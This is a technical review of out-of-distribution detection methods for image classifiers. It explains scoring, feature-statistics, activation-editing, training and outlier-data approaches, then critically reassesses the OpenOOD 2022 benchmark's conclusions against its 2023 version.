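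x̃ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ log p_ŷ(x; T))

Here ŷ is the predicted class, and the gradient ∇ₓ measures how each pixel affects the predicted probability. The OOD score is 1 minus the highest probability for the altered image x̃.

At a very high temperature, such as 1,000, the exponentials become almost linear, so the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the highest logit and the others. The dog's gaps of 1 and 8 average 4.5, and the apple's gaps of 4 and 4 average 4. Raising the temperature alone therefore reverses MSP's ranking and makes the apple more suspicious than the dog.

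The change shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that makes the predicted class more probable. Liang and colleagues found that the gradient tends to be larger for ID images, so the same change raises their predicted-class probability more and widens the gap to OOD images. Computing the gradient requires a backward pass for each test image.

On one CIFAR-10 classifier, ODIN cut FPR@95 on cropped Tiny ImageNet images from 34.7% to 4.3%. But Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each OOD set, using 1,000 images from that set. They report that the choice of tuning images seems unimportant. Even so, the test was easier than deployment would be, because nobody can tune on unknown objects in advance.

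OpenOOD also includes two related scores. TempScale uses a temperature but does not alter the image. GradNorm measures how far the predicted probabilities are from a uniform distribution and takes the gradient of that distance with respect to the last layer's weights. A small gradient suggests that the image is out-of-distribution.

### Statistics of stored features

An image can have very unusual features that cancel out when the last layer adds them up into logits. Scores based on logits can't detect these features, but feature-based scores can because they compare an image's features directly with those of the training images.

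The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features h are from the nearest class average, taking into account how much features normally vary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute

M(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average feature vector of the training images in class c. The matrix Σ is the covariance, which describes how the features vary around their class averages, and all classes share it. Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image that is 2 units from the class average in the first feature gets a distance of (2/2)² = 1. An image that is 2 units away in the second gets (2/0.5)² = 16, because such a deviation is much rarer.

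This assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud with the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by showing that such clouds would lead to exactly the softmax formula, but other distributions can lead to the same formula. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested whether the features of each class are normally distributed and rejected that hypothesis. With thousands of images per class, though, such a test can reject normality even when the deviation from it is harmless.

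Lee and colleagues added two refinements. They alter the test image, much as ODIN does, to bring it closer to the nearest class, and they compute the distance at several layers and take a weighted sum, with weights learned from validation samples. These refinements account for the method's lead over ODIN in one of their tests, with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD. AUROC was 89.9% for MSP, 96.7% for ODIN, 93.9% for the plain Mahalanobis distance and 99.1% with both refinements. OpenOOD lists the single-layer version as MDS and the multi-layer version as MDSEns. A later variant, RMDS, also uses the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together as a background score.

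The nearest-neighbour method, KNN, drops the Gaussian assumption. Sun and colleagues store the features of every training image, scaled so that each feature vector has length 1. They scale a test image's features in the same way, giving z, and compute

r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest stored vector. They used k = 50 on CIFAR-10 and k = 200 on CIFAR-100. With k = 50, a single odd training image that happens to lie nearby can't make an OOD image look familiar. The scaling means that only the direction of the features counts, and Sun and colleagues found it to be essential to good results.

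On the same CIFAR-10 classifier, KNN had an average AUROC of 94.6%, compared with 86.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. This difference is better evidence against the Gaussian assumption than the normality test. The Mahalanobis distance did better on SVHN, however, with 97.8% against 95.5% for KNN. On Places365, KNN had 89.9% and the Mahalanobis distance had 69.6%.

KNN's main drawback is the storage it needs. Storing 512 features for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes about 100 megabytes. For ImageNet-1K, storing the 2,048 features that a ResNet-50 produces for each training image takes about 10 gigabytes. Zhang and colleagues also warn that stored features can expose a detector to attacks on the privacy of the training data.

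ViM, short for virtual-logit matching (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), combines features and logits. Training features mostly lie in a limited number of directions, so an input whose feature vector has a large component in other directions may be out-of-distribution. The method has three steps.

1. It finds the D directions that capture most of the training features' size, after a shift that removes the last layer's constant terms. The part of an image's features that lies outside these directions is the residual, r.
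2. It converts the length of the residual into an extra logit, z₀ = α‖r‖. The constant α is the average maximum logit on training images divided by their average residual length, so that the extra logit has a typical size.
3. It adds z₀ to the ordinary logits as if there were an additional "unknown" class, and uses that class's softmax probability as the OOD score:

ViM score = exp(z₀) / [exp(z₀) + Σ_k exp(z_k)]

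If the apple's logits are 4, 0 and 0 and its extra logit is 2, its ViM score is 0.12. An image with the same ordinary logits but an extra logit of 5 scores 0.72. MSP, the maximum logit and energy each give the two images the same score.

Wang and colleagues show that ViM ranks images exactly as the sum of z₀ and the energy score would, so it is the energy score with a correction for unusual features. Combining the two makes sense because they fail on different images. In their ImageNet experiments, feature-based scores did well on Textures but worse on iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals that requires fine distinctions between classes. On one large network, ViM averaged 90.9% over four OOD sets, compared with 86.6% for the best alternative.

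Several other methods in OpenOOD store less. SHE keeps one template of features for each class, and KL-Matching keeps one template of predicted probabilities. OpenMax fits a statistical distribution to the training images and uses it to estimate the probability of an unknown class. Gram checks for abnormal correlations among the network's features.

Any of these methods can be hard to use for someone who downloads a classifier without its training data. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) cite this difficulty in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* as a reason for their method, which rescales an image's logits without using training statistics.

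### Edited activations

After ReAct or ASH edits the activations, the network computes its logits as usual. The detector can then compute any output score from those logits, and energy is a common choice.

ReAct limits large activations. *ReAct* (2021) replaces each penultimate-layer feature hᵢ with

h̄ᵢ = min(hᵢ, c)

The cap c is a percentile of the activations on ID images. At the 90th percentile, 90% of ID activations lie below c and are unchanged. The method is based on the idea that a few extreme activations can raise an OOD image's logits.

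Suppose the logit for "frog" is the sum of four features. A frog has features 1, 1, 1 and 1, for a logit of 4, while an apple has 0, 0, 0 and 5, for a logit of 5. Capping each feature at 1.5 leaves the frog's logit at 4 but lowers the apple's to 1.5, so the frog now has the higher maximum logit, as it should.

*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced ASH, which removes most of an image's activations at a late layer and adjusts the rest. The ASH-S version sets all activations below a chosen percentile to zero and multiplies the rest by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the sum of the activations before pruning and s₂ is the sum afterwards. For example, if the activations are 4, 3, 1 and 0 and half are pruned, s₁ is 8 and s₂ is 7. The factor is then about 3.14, and the activations become roughly 12.5, 9.4, 0 and 0. A later method, SCALE, keeps the multiplication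 but drops the pruning.

ReAct shrinks the largest activations, while ASH-S keeps and enlarges them, so the explanation for ReAct can't explain ASH. The evidence for both is mainly that they work on the tested networks. Both need very little storage because ReAct keeps only one number, the cap, and ASH takes its percentile from the test image. DICE, a related method, instead edits the last layer's weights, keeping only some of them.

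### Changed training

Training methods are based on the idea that a classifier trained only to tell known classes apart may not learn what a detector needs. Each method adds to or changes the usual cross-entropy training in a different way.

A confidence branch (ConfBranch in OpenOOD) is an extra output c, between 0 and 1, with which the network estimates how reliable its own prediction is. During training, the network can get help with the answer, but has to pay for it:

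p′ = c·p + (1 − c)·y

loss = −log p′_y − λ log c

Here p is the prediction, y is the correct label, and p′_y is the blended probability of the correct class. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of only 0.2. With c = 1, the prediction is not blended with the label, and the loss is 1.61. With c = 0.5, the blended probability is 0.6, and if λ is 0.5, the total loss falls to 0.86. For an image the network already classifies correctly with 95% probability, lowering c from 1 to 0.5 would raise the loss from 0.05 to 0.37. The network thus learns to lower c on difficult images, and at test time a low c serves as a warning that an image may be out-of-distribution.

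Wang and colleagues describe the method as using misclassified ID images in place of OOD images during training. Its weakness is that these difficult images of known classes may have little in common with unknown objects. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues on Places365, a confidence branch had an average AUROC of 31.1%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

G-ODIN splits each logit into two learned parts:

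z_k = h_k(x) / g(x)

*Generalized ODIN* (2020) divides h_k, which measures how well the image fits class k, by g, a single number for the whole image. This follows the rule that the probability of a class, given that the image is ID, equals the joint probability of the class and ID divided by the probability of ID. The paper interprets g both as an estimate of the probability that the image is ID and as a temperature that the network learns for each image. The class labels don't force g to have this meaning, because the training data contain only ID images. The score can be based on either g or the largest h_k. G-ODIN also keeps ODIN's small change to the test image but chooses the size of the change, ε, without OOD images.

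Rotation prediction (RotPred) trains the network to predict both the class of each image and whether the image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This requires learning what the known objects look like the right way up. The rotation should be harder to predict for unfamiliar objects, and harder still for woven cloth, which has no right way up. The score combines the uncertainty of both predictions.

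CSI uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image and different features to different images. CSI also treats a strongly changed version, such as a rotated one, as a different image, so that the network learns features that react to such changes. It is one of the more elaborate methods because it averages over several altered copies of each test image. Yang and colleagues ran it without class labels in the first OpenOOD benchmark.

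VOS creates artificial outliers by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and drawing points from its sparse outer regions. It then trains the network to separate these points from real features by their energy. Because the outliers are feature vectors, VOS does not require collecting or generating outlier images. Like the Mahalanobis distance, it assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. A successor, NPOS, replaces this assumption with a nearest-neighbour approach.

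LogitNorm makes the smallest change. It divides the logits by their overall length before computing the loss:

loss = −log { exp[z_y / (τ‖z‖)] / Σ_k exp[z_k / (τ‖z‖)] }

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared logits, and τ is a fixed temperature. With ordinary cross-entropy, a network can lower its loss by making its logits larger, even when it has learned nothing new about the image. Logits of 2, 0 and 0 give the first class a probability of 79%, and doubling them to 4, 0 and 0 raises this to 96%. LogitNorm scales both sets to 1, 0 and 0 before dividing by τ, so the network can lower its loss only by changing the logits' proportions.

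LogitNorm keeps the size of the logits out of the loss, which removes the incentive for overconfidence. The maximum logit and energy scores depend on that size, so a score that works well on an ordinary classifier may work differently on one trained with LogitNorm.

OpenOOD includes other training methods. MOS sorts the classes into groups and gives each group an "others" option, so an image that looks like "others" in every group is probably out-of-distribution. ARPL learns a point for each class that represents everything outside that class. CIDER pulls the features of each class together and pushes the classes apart. A deep ensemble trains several networks and combines their predictions, while MC-Dropout gets several predictions from one network by randomly switching off parts of it.

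### Added outlier data

Outlier Exposure teaches the network to be uncertain about outliers by adding a second term to the loss:

loss = CE(p(x), y) + λ·CE(p(x_out), u)

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on a training image x. In the second, x_out is an outlier image and u is a uniform label, which assigns 1/K to each of the K classes. With ten classes, the second cross-entropy is lowest, at 2.30, when the model gives every class the same probability on the outlier. It rises to 4.15 when the model gives one class 91% and each of the others 1%. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts toward the total loss.

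A uniform prediction fixes only the differences between the logits. Logits of 4, 4 and 4 satisfy Outlier Exposure perfectly, but their energy is −5.10, which is lower and so less suspicious than the apple's −4.04. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed an alternative for use with the energy score:

extra loss = max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

E is the energy, and m_in and m_out are chosen limits. The first term penalises ID images whose energy is above m_in, and the second penalises outliers whose energy is below m_out.

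Liu and colleagues compared both approaches on a network already trained on CIFAR-10. MSP on the original network had an average AUROC of 90.9%. Fine-tuning raised this to 98.3% with Outlier Exposure and 98.9% with the energy loss. The choice of outliers probably helped, because they came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which is also the source of CIFAR-10, although Liu and colleagues removed the CIFAR images. Few users have millions of outliers that match their training images so closely in format and style.

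If some dogs remain among the outliers by accident, Outlier Exposure trains a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about dogs. UDG addresses this by clustering the labelled training images together with the unlabelled extra images. When one known class dominates a cluster, UDG treats the extra images in it as members of that class. It uses the remaining extra images as outliers. The method suits the realistic case where someone has many unsorted images, but the added clustering step can make mistakes.

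MCD gives the network two classification outputs and trains them to disagree on outliers. MixOE blends outliers with ID images and trains the network to be less confident as the outlier's share grows. With all these methods, the network may learn to recognise the particular outliers it has seen rather than unfamiliar images in general. Yang and colleagues call this an open problem.

### What the methods need

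The table shows the main requirements of each family. "Tuning" refers to settings that may be chosen in a benchmark using OOD validation images.

| Family | Retraining | Kept from the training data | Tuning | Outlier images in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, maximum logit, energy | no | nothing | none | no |
| ODIN | no | nothing | T and ε | no |
| Mahalanobis distance | no | class averages and covariance | image change and layer weights, if used | no |
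| ViM | no | main feature directions and α | number of directions | no |
| KNN | no | features of all training images | k | no |
| ReAct | no | one cap | percentile | no |
| ASH | no | nothing | percentile | no |
| Training methods | yes | usually nothing | varies | no |
| Outlier Exposure, UDG | yes | nothing | varies | yes |

To tune a post-hoc method, Zhang and colleagues try several values for its settings and keep the one with the best AUROC on validation images. For the CIFAR classifiers, the OOD validation images come from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that are not in the test sets. This is much fairer than tuning on the test sets, but ODIN, KNN and ASH still benefit from using some OOD images for tuning, while MSP can't because it has no settings to tune. Some settings can be tuned without OOD images. Lee and colleagues report that they could tune the Mahalanobis method with ID images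 alone and keep its performance.

By these criteria PixMix, with its retraining and extra pictures, is more demanding than every post-hoc score.

### Combining them

Augmentation, training methods and scores act at different stages, so a user can often combine all three. A classifier trained with PixMix still produces features and logits that KNN or energy can use. A table that ranks PixMix against KNN leaves out the option of using KNN on a PixMix classifier. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training methods could improve further with post-hoc scores.

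Sun and colleagues tried such a combination on CIFAR-10. When they replaced ordinary training with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of images in the same class, KNN's average AUROC rose from 94.6% to 97.9%. CSI, which has more complicated scoring, reached 95.9%.

Zhang and colleagues found an even larger effect for augmentation on ImageNet-1K. With ordinary training, near-OOD AUROC was 76.0% for MSP and 78.2% for ASH. With AugMix, it was 77.5% for MSP and 82.2% for ASH. Combining AugMix and ASH thus gained 6.1 points over MSP with ordinary training, while their separate gains add up to 3.6 points.

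Some pairs work less well. On ImageNet-200, RegMixup raised the near-OOD AUROC of MSP from 83.3% to 84.1% but lowered that of ASH from 82.4% to 79.4%. Testing RegMixup with only one of these scores would therefore give a misleading picture of its effect.

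## What did the first OpenOOD benchmark find in 2022?

Yang and colleagues took methods and test sets from several fields and ran them in one codebase. Four of their nine benchmarks test standard OOD detection, with MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as the training sets. Four more come from open-set recognition, where researchers split a single dataset by class. In CIFAR-6/4, for example, the network learns six of the CIFAR-10 classes and must flag images of the other four.

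The ninth benchmark, MVTec-AD, comes from anomaly detection and contains photographs of industrial products, some scratched or otherwise defective. It has no class labels, so only the four anomaly-detection methods could run on it, and it does not affect the three conclusions. Yang and colleagues count 35 methods, but their main table has 34 rows.

### A common set-up

The benchmark used ResNet-18 for every CIFAR classifier, ResNet-50 for every ImageNet classifier, and LeNet, a much smaller network, for MNIST. It trained the methods that require training for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, learning rate and weight decay. These shared settings prevent a new method from winning just because its inventors gave it a larger network or a longer training schedule, but they may handicap methods designed for other settings.

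For methods with adjustable settings, Yang and colleagues tried only the five most common values and kept the one with the best AUROC on validation images. For temperature scaling on ImageNet, these values were 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The public code, OpenOOD (2022), has a mode that runs this search automatically.

The OOD validation images for ImageNet came from OpenImage-O, which also supplied one of the test sets. Tuning could therefore adapt a method to one of the test collections, a possible advantage over MSP, which has nothing to tune. Zhang and colleagues later wrote that the first version had not kept its OOD training, validation and test data strictly separate.

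The test sets also differed somewhat from those of 2023. For both CIFAR datasets, the far-OOD group included FashionMNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) instead of SVHN (images of house numbers). For ImageNet, the near-OOD group contained iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O and Species, and the far-OOD group contained Textures, MNIST and SVHN. The far-OOD test for ImageNet was easy because MNIST's handwritten digits look very little like ImageNet photographs.

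Most of the work ran on two Nvidia RTX 3060 graphics cards, modest hardware for a benchmark of this size. Yang and colleagues acknowledge as weaknesses that they ran each method only once and did not run any training methods on ImageNet.

### The main results

The table gives AUROC in percent, near-OOD first and far-OOD second. The last column is the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Method | Type | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Accuracy |
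|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | post-hoc | 86.9 / 89.6 | 80.1 / 77.6 | 69.3 / 86.2 | 77.1 |
| KNN | post-hoc | 90.5 / 92.8 | 79.9 / 82.2 | 80.8 / 98.0 | 77.1 |
| ViM | post-hoc | 88.0 / 92.7 | 74.9 / 82.4 | 79.9 / 98.4 | 77.1 |
| LogitNorm | training | 92.5 / 96.7 | 78.4 / 81.3 | not tested | 76.5 |
| G-ODIN | training | 89.0 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 86.0 | not tested | 74.5 |
| Deep ensemble | several networks | 90.6 / 93.2 | 82.7 / 80.7 | not tested | 80.5 |
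| Mixup | augmentation | 85.3 / 86.4 | 80.5 / 78.6 | not tested | 78.7 |
| CutMix | augmentation | 87.8 / 90.2 | 80.7 / 79.2 | not tested | 79.2 |
| PixMix | augmentation | 93.1 / 95.7 | 79.6 / 85.5 | not tested | 77.1 |

A different method has the best result on each of the four CIFAR tests: PixMix on CIFAR-10 near-OOD, LogitNorm on CIFAR-10 far-OOD, the deep ensemble on CIFAR-100 near-OOD and G-ODIN on CIFAR-100 far-OOD. On ImageNet, KNN has the best near-OOD result and ViM the best far-OOD result.

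The gain from replacing MSP depends heavily on the test. The best method on each test beats MSP by 11.5 points on ImageNet near-OOD, 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 near-OOD and only 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 near-OOD. The CIFAR-100 gain requires training an ensemble of several networks, which took 15,380 seconds in total.

Only the deep ensemble, CutMix and temperature scaling beat MSP on all four CIFAR tests in the full comparison. Temperature scaling, which just divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, scored 87.9% and 91.0% on CIFAR-10 and 80.5% and 81.4% on CIFAR-100. PixMix, KNN and LogitNorm scored slightly below MSP on CIFAR-100 near-OOD.

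Yang and colleagues were surprised that scores were generally higher on ImageNet than on the CIFAR datasets. Compared with CIFAR-10, this is true mainly of far-OOD detection, where 11 of the 13 methods listed as post-hoc did better on ImageNet. On near-OOD detection, 10 of the 13 did worse on ImageNet. Since the OOD images also differ between the datasets, neither comparison is much evidence of whether ImageNet itself is harder.

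### Did preprocessing methods achieve the best score?

The results section of the 2022 paper makes a stronger claim than its introduction. One heading reads "Data Augmentation is the Most Effective Method Type", and the text below it adds that PixMix and CutMix also excel on most of the other benchmarks. The next table compares the best method on each test with the best of the three augmentations. The first four tests are from open-set recognition.

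| Test | Best method | Best augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-6/4 | energy, 98.1 | CutMix, 96.3 |
| CIFAR-6/4 | PixMix, 90.9 | PixMix, 90.9 |
| CIFAR-50/50 | KNN, 83.4 | Mixup, 81.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet-20/180 | Mixup, 76.2 | Mixup, 76.2 |
| MNIST, near-OOD | Mahalanobis, 98.0 | CutMix, 94.0 |
| MNIST, far-OOD | Gram, 99.8 | PixMix, 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | PixMix, 93.1 | PixMix, 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | LogitNorm, 96.7 | PixMix, 95.7 |
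| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | deep ensemble, 82.7 | CutMix, 80.7 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | G-ODIN, 86.0 | PixMix, 85.5 |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | KNN, 80.8 | not tested |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | ViM, 98.4 | not tested |

Data augmentation methods had the best score in three of the ten tests that included them. Two of those tests were the open-set benchmarks CIFAR-6/4 and Tiny ImageNet-20/180, which have no results for LogitNorm, G-ODIN or the other training methods. The only test where an augmentation method beat all of those training methods was CIFAR-10 near-OOD, where PixMix scored 0.6 points higher than LogitNorm.

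The introduction's cautious claim that these methods "can achieve the best score" is therefore true, but readers could easily take it to mean that they usually do, which is false.

The averages in the 2022 paper make PixMix look somewhat stronger than it was. PixMix averages 88.8% on near-OOD images and KNN 86.9%, but KNN's average includes ImageNet, where it scored 80.8%, and PixMix's does not. Over the three training sets on which both ran, KNN averages 89.0% and the deep ensemble 89.8%, so PixMix comes third. Yang and colleagues warn in the caption that only some of the averages are comparable. On far-OOD images, PixMix has the highest average over the same three sets, at 93.5%, about a point above LogitNorm.

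A better argument for augmentation as a type of method is that none of the three augmentations failed badly. They average 88.7% on CIFAR-10 near-OOD, compared with about 79% for both the post-hoc methods and the training methods. Those two groups include some very poor results, such as 54.8% for GradNorm and 36.6% for OpenGAN, which trains a second network to recognise unfamiliar features. But MSP on an ordinary classifier didn't fail badly either, and its 80.1% on CIFAR-100 near-OOD nearly matches the augmentations' average of 80.3%.

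The three methods also gave different results. Mixup, whose performance Yang and colleagues describe as excellent, was worse than MSP on both CIFAR-10 tests and both MNIST tests. This agrees with Pinto and colleagues' finding that Mixup makes models uncertain about ordinary images. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out of distribution Detection* (2025) reports related harm in widely used ImageNet classifiers, where mixup and label smoothing (which moves part of each label's weight to the wrong classes) lowered the maximum logit more for ID images than for OOD images. In the 2022 benchmark, CutMix was better than MSP on all four CIFAR tests, but by no more than 1.6 points.

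PixMix was the only one of the three with large gains, and they were uneven. It beat MSP by 5.6 points on CIFAR-6/4, where the classifier knows six classes, and by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 near-OOD, where it knows ten. On Tiny ImageNet-20/180, with twenty known classes, the gain was 0.5 points. PixMix was 3.0 points worse than MSP with fifty classes and 0.5 points worse with a hundred. Five single runs on different datasets can't establish that the number of classes caused these differences, but they make it risky to expect PixMix to help with near-OOD images on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

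On far-OOD images, by contrast, PixMix improved on MSP by 7.9 points for CIFAR-100. The gain resembles the one in Hendrycks and colleagues' own tests, where PixMix helped most with images that looked nothing like the training data. An anomaly-detection method called DRÆM scored 85.4% on this test, almost matching PixMix's 85.5%, but only 72.7% on CIFAR-100 near-OOD. DRÆM ignores class labels and compares each image with a reconstruction of it, so a high far-OOD score on CIFAR-100 doesn't require much knowledge of the classes.

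Augmentation produces a classifier, not an OOD score, so the size of PixMix's gain also depends on which score was computed from the augmented classifiers. Yang and colleagues don't name that score in the 2022 paper. It was probably MSP, which they call the most basic baseline and which Zhang and colleagues later used, along with other scores, on augmented classifiers.

PixMix accounts for the full 6.2-point gain on CIFAR-10 near-OOD if the detector was MSP, but for only 2.6 points if it was KNN, because the right comparison is then KNN on an ordinary classifier.

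### Was outlier data unnecessary?

Yang and colleagues tested three methods that train on outlier data.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 76.4 / 75.2 | 63.7 / 71.0 | 51.4 |
| MCD | 25.7 / 25.4 | 49.7 / 33.8 | 77.8 |
| UDG | 91.9 / 93.4 | 75.8 / 67.7 | 77.2 |

They based their conclusion on a comparison between UDG, the best of the three, and KNN, which they considered the best method without extra data. UDG was ahead on both CIFAR-10 tests, although they write that it was ahead only on near-OOD. Its far-OOD lead was 93.4% to 92.8%. On CIFAR-100 it was far behind, especially on far-OOD images, where KNN scored 82.2%. LogitNorm is better evidence for their conclusion than KNN, because it also retrains the classifier and it beat UDG on all four tests without any outliers.

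A good detector therefore doesn't need outlier data, though such data may still help. The results for Outlier Exposure are too strange to settle whether it does. The method's AUROC on CIFAR-10 near-OOD was 10.5 points below that of MSP, whereas Liu and colleagues had found that the same method gave a large improvement on CIFAR-10.

The outliers were probably part of the problem. Yang and colleagues used the whole Tiny ImageNet training set, which they acknowledge is not purely OOD, and they say that the methods other than UDG were not tuned to accept such data. When they cleaned the 10,000 Tiny ImageNet test images, they removed 1,207 that show CIFAR-10 classes and 2,502 that show CIFAR-100 classes. The training images cover the same 200 Tiny ImageNet classes, so about 12% of the outliers for CIFAR-10 and 25% for CIFAR-100 were probably ID.

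Outlier Exposure trains the network to be uncertain about these images, while the ordinary part of the loss rewards confident answers for the same kind of object. This conflict may explain why the CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy fell to 51.4%, compared with 77.1% under ordinary training. It may not explain the whole drop, since MCD used the same outliers and reached 77.8%. UDG did better than Outlier Exposure, as expected of a method that tries to pick out known classes from the extra images.

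Another flaw should have helped these methods. Tiny ImageNet was also one of the two near-OOD test sets, so the training outliers shared classes with half of the near-OOD test. Zhang and colleagues write that this turned detection into a trivial supervised task. Outlier Exposure still lost to MSP after training on some of the unknown classes, which suggests that the training went wrong. It scored 94.8% on CIFAR-10 near-OOD in the second version of OpenOOD, which used cleaner outliers.

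The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the one about preprocessing. PixMix, which had the best CIFAR-10 near-OOD score, trains on thousands of fractals and feature visualisations, but Yang and colleagues list it among the augmentations and don't mark it as using extra data. PixMix may keep most of its benefit without these pictures, as Hendrycks and colleagues found on CIFAR-100, but the 2022 benchmark did not test that version.

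### Did post-hoc methods outperform training methods?

The table compares the 13 methods that Yang and colleagues list as needing no training with the 8 that change the training without using outlier data. It gives the median and best AUROC in each group on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the only benchmarks on which both groups were tested.

| Test | Post-hoc, median | Training, median | Post-hoc, best | Training, best |
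|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, near-OOD | 91.5 | 78.4 | 98.0 | 93.9 |
| MNIST, far-OOD | 98.5 | 85.4 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 85.8 | 88.2 | 90.5 | 92.5 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 88.8 | 90.9 | 92.8 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 75.5 | 71.4 | 81.0 | 78.4 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 77.6 | 73.0 | 82.4 | 86.0 |

Post-hoc methods have a higher median score than the other methods on MNIST and CIFAR-100, and a lower one on CIFAR-10. When the best method from each group is compared, the post-hoc method scores higher on three tests and lower on three, even though the post-hoc group has more chances at a high score, with 13 methods against 8. The introduction's wording, "generally no worse", describes these results fairly. The closing section's claim that post-hoc methods "generally outperform" the others depends on which summary is used, and neither summary supports it on CIFAR-10.

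The medians also don't show how little most post-hoc methods improved on MSP, the most basic of them. On the four CIFAR tests, the other 12 beat MSP in 13 of 48 comparisons, and the 8 training methods beat it in 13 of 32. On CIFAR-100 near-OOD, the only one of these 20 methods to beat MSP was the maximum logit, a post-hoc method, by 0.9 points.

On ImageNet, by contrast, the other post-hoc methods beat MSP in 20 of 24 comparisons, often by a wide margin. Yang and colleagues cite such results as evidence of steady progress in post-hoc detection, and on ImageNet they are right. But the benchmark tested no training methods on ImageNet, so the strongest results for post-hoc methods don't help show whether post-hoc or training methods are better.

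Some of the training methods may also have run under poor conditions. MOS produced a CIFAR-100 classifier with only 63.5% accuracy, and CSI, which ran without class labels, reached 61.2%. Failures like these lower the median of the training group. They show that such methods can go wrong under standard settings, but they are weak evidence about what the methods can do with settings adapted to them.

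Running time is a stronger argument for post-hoc methods. On CIFAR-100 they took between 56 and 1,113 seconds, excluding the time to train the classifier, while the training methods took between 2,373 and 34,453 seconds. For someone who already has a classifier, a post-hoc method is the obvious choice even if it only performs as well as a training method, because it needs no retraining.

### Errors and single runs

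A few figures in the 2022 table look wrong. Energy and the maximum logit usually rank images similarly, and outside CIFAR-100 their AUROCs were within two points on every test. But on CIFAR-100 near-OOD, the maximum logit scored 81.0% and energy 71.3%.

A bug or a badly chosen setting is a more likely cause than a real difference between the two. Zhang and colleagues fixed some implementation bugs for the second version, where the same two scores reached 81.1% and 80.9%. Summaries like the median are sensitive to a single bad entry. Replacing this figure would raise the post-hoc median on CIFAR-100 near-OOD from 75.5% to 79.5%, which would strengthen the case for post-hoc methods on that test.

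MCD's 25.7% on CIFAR-10 near-OOD is also suspicious because it is so far below 50%, which means that MCD consistently rated OOD images as more familiar than ID ones. Reversing the sign of its score would give 74.3%. OpenGAN's printed near-OOD average is 68.8%, but the three results it covers average 49.6%.

Temperature scaling has a smaller discrepancy. Dividing every logit by the same positive number can't change which one is largest, so accuracy should stay at the ordinary classifier's 77.1%, but the table gives 76.8%. Perhaps that row came from a different network or a slightly different set of test images. If so, that difference could explain part of temperature scaling's advantage over MSP.

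Several of the paper's authors had helped develop methods in the comparison, including PixMix, KNN, ViM and VOS. They were well placed to implement these correctly, and the results show no obvious sign of favouritism, since VOS did poorly on CIFAR-100 and has the longest running time in the table.

None of these oddities involves PixMix's own results. But those results come from a single run, so the 2022 figures cannot show whether PixMix's 0.6-point lead over LogitNorm would hold in a second run.

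## Did the 2022 findings survive the larger benchmark?

OpenOOD version 1.5 came out in June 2023, and Zhang and colleagues published the journal version of its results in October 2024. The 2022 conclusion about outlier data held up least well. Outlier Exposure, which had lost to MSP in 2022, now had the best near-OOD result on all three training sets it was tested on. Post-hoc methods still beat special training on ImageNet-1K but lost to it on CIFAR-10. Augmentation gave mixed results, and PixMix, the strongest augmentation method in 2022, did worse than ordinary training on some of the new tests.

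### What changed

Version 1.5 covers 40 methods: 20 post-hoc, 10 that train without outlier data, 4 that train with it, and 6 augmentations. Its four training sets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues left out the open-set benchmarks because those benchmarks have too few classes to represent real use well.

That decision removed CIFAR-6/4 and Tiny ImageNet-20/180, two of the three tests that an augmentation had won in 2022. The third was CIFAR-10 near-OOD, where PixMix narrowly beat LogitNorm. The journal paper gives augmentation results only for the two ImageNet training sets, so we can't tell from it whether that lead was real.

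Zhang and colleagues trained each method three times and reported the average and standard deviation, except on ImageNet-1K, where the results still come from one network per method. Some methods vary far more than others. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, the standard deviation was 0.08 points for LogitNorm, 0.25 for MSP, 1.04 for ASH and 7.68 for OpenGAN. A single run, as in 2022, is therefore a much more reliable measure of LogitNorm's performance than of OpenGAN's.

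The training conditions also changed. Zhang and colleagues used each method's official code and settings where they could, which helps methods that need unusual settings. On ImageNet-1K, they used official trained networks when these existed. Otherwise, they fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 with the method for 30 epochs, which may be too short for a method designed to be used from the start of training.

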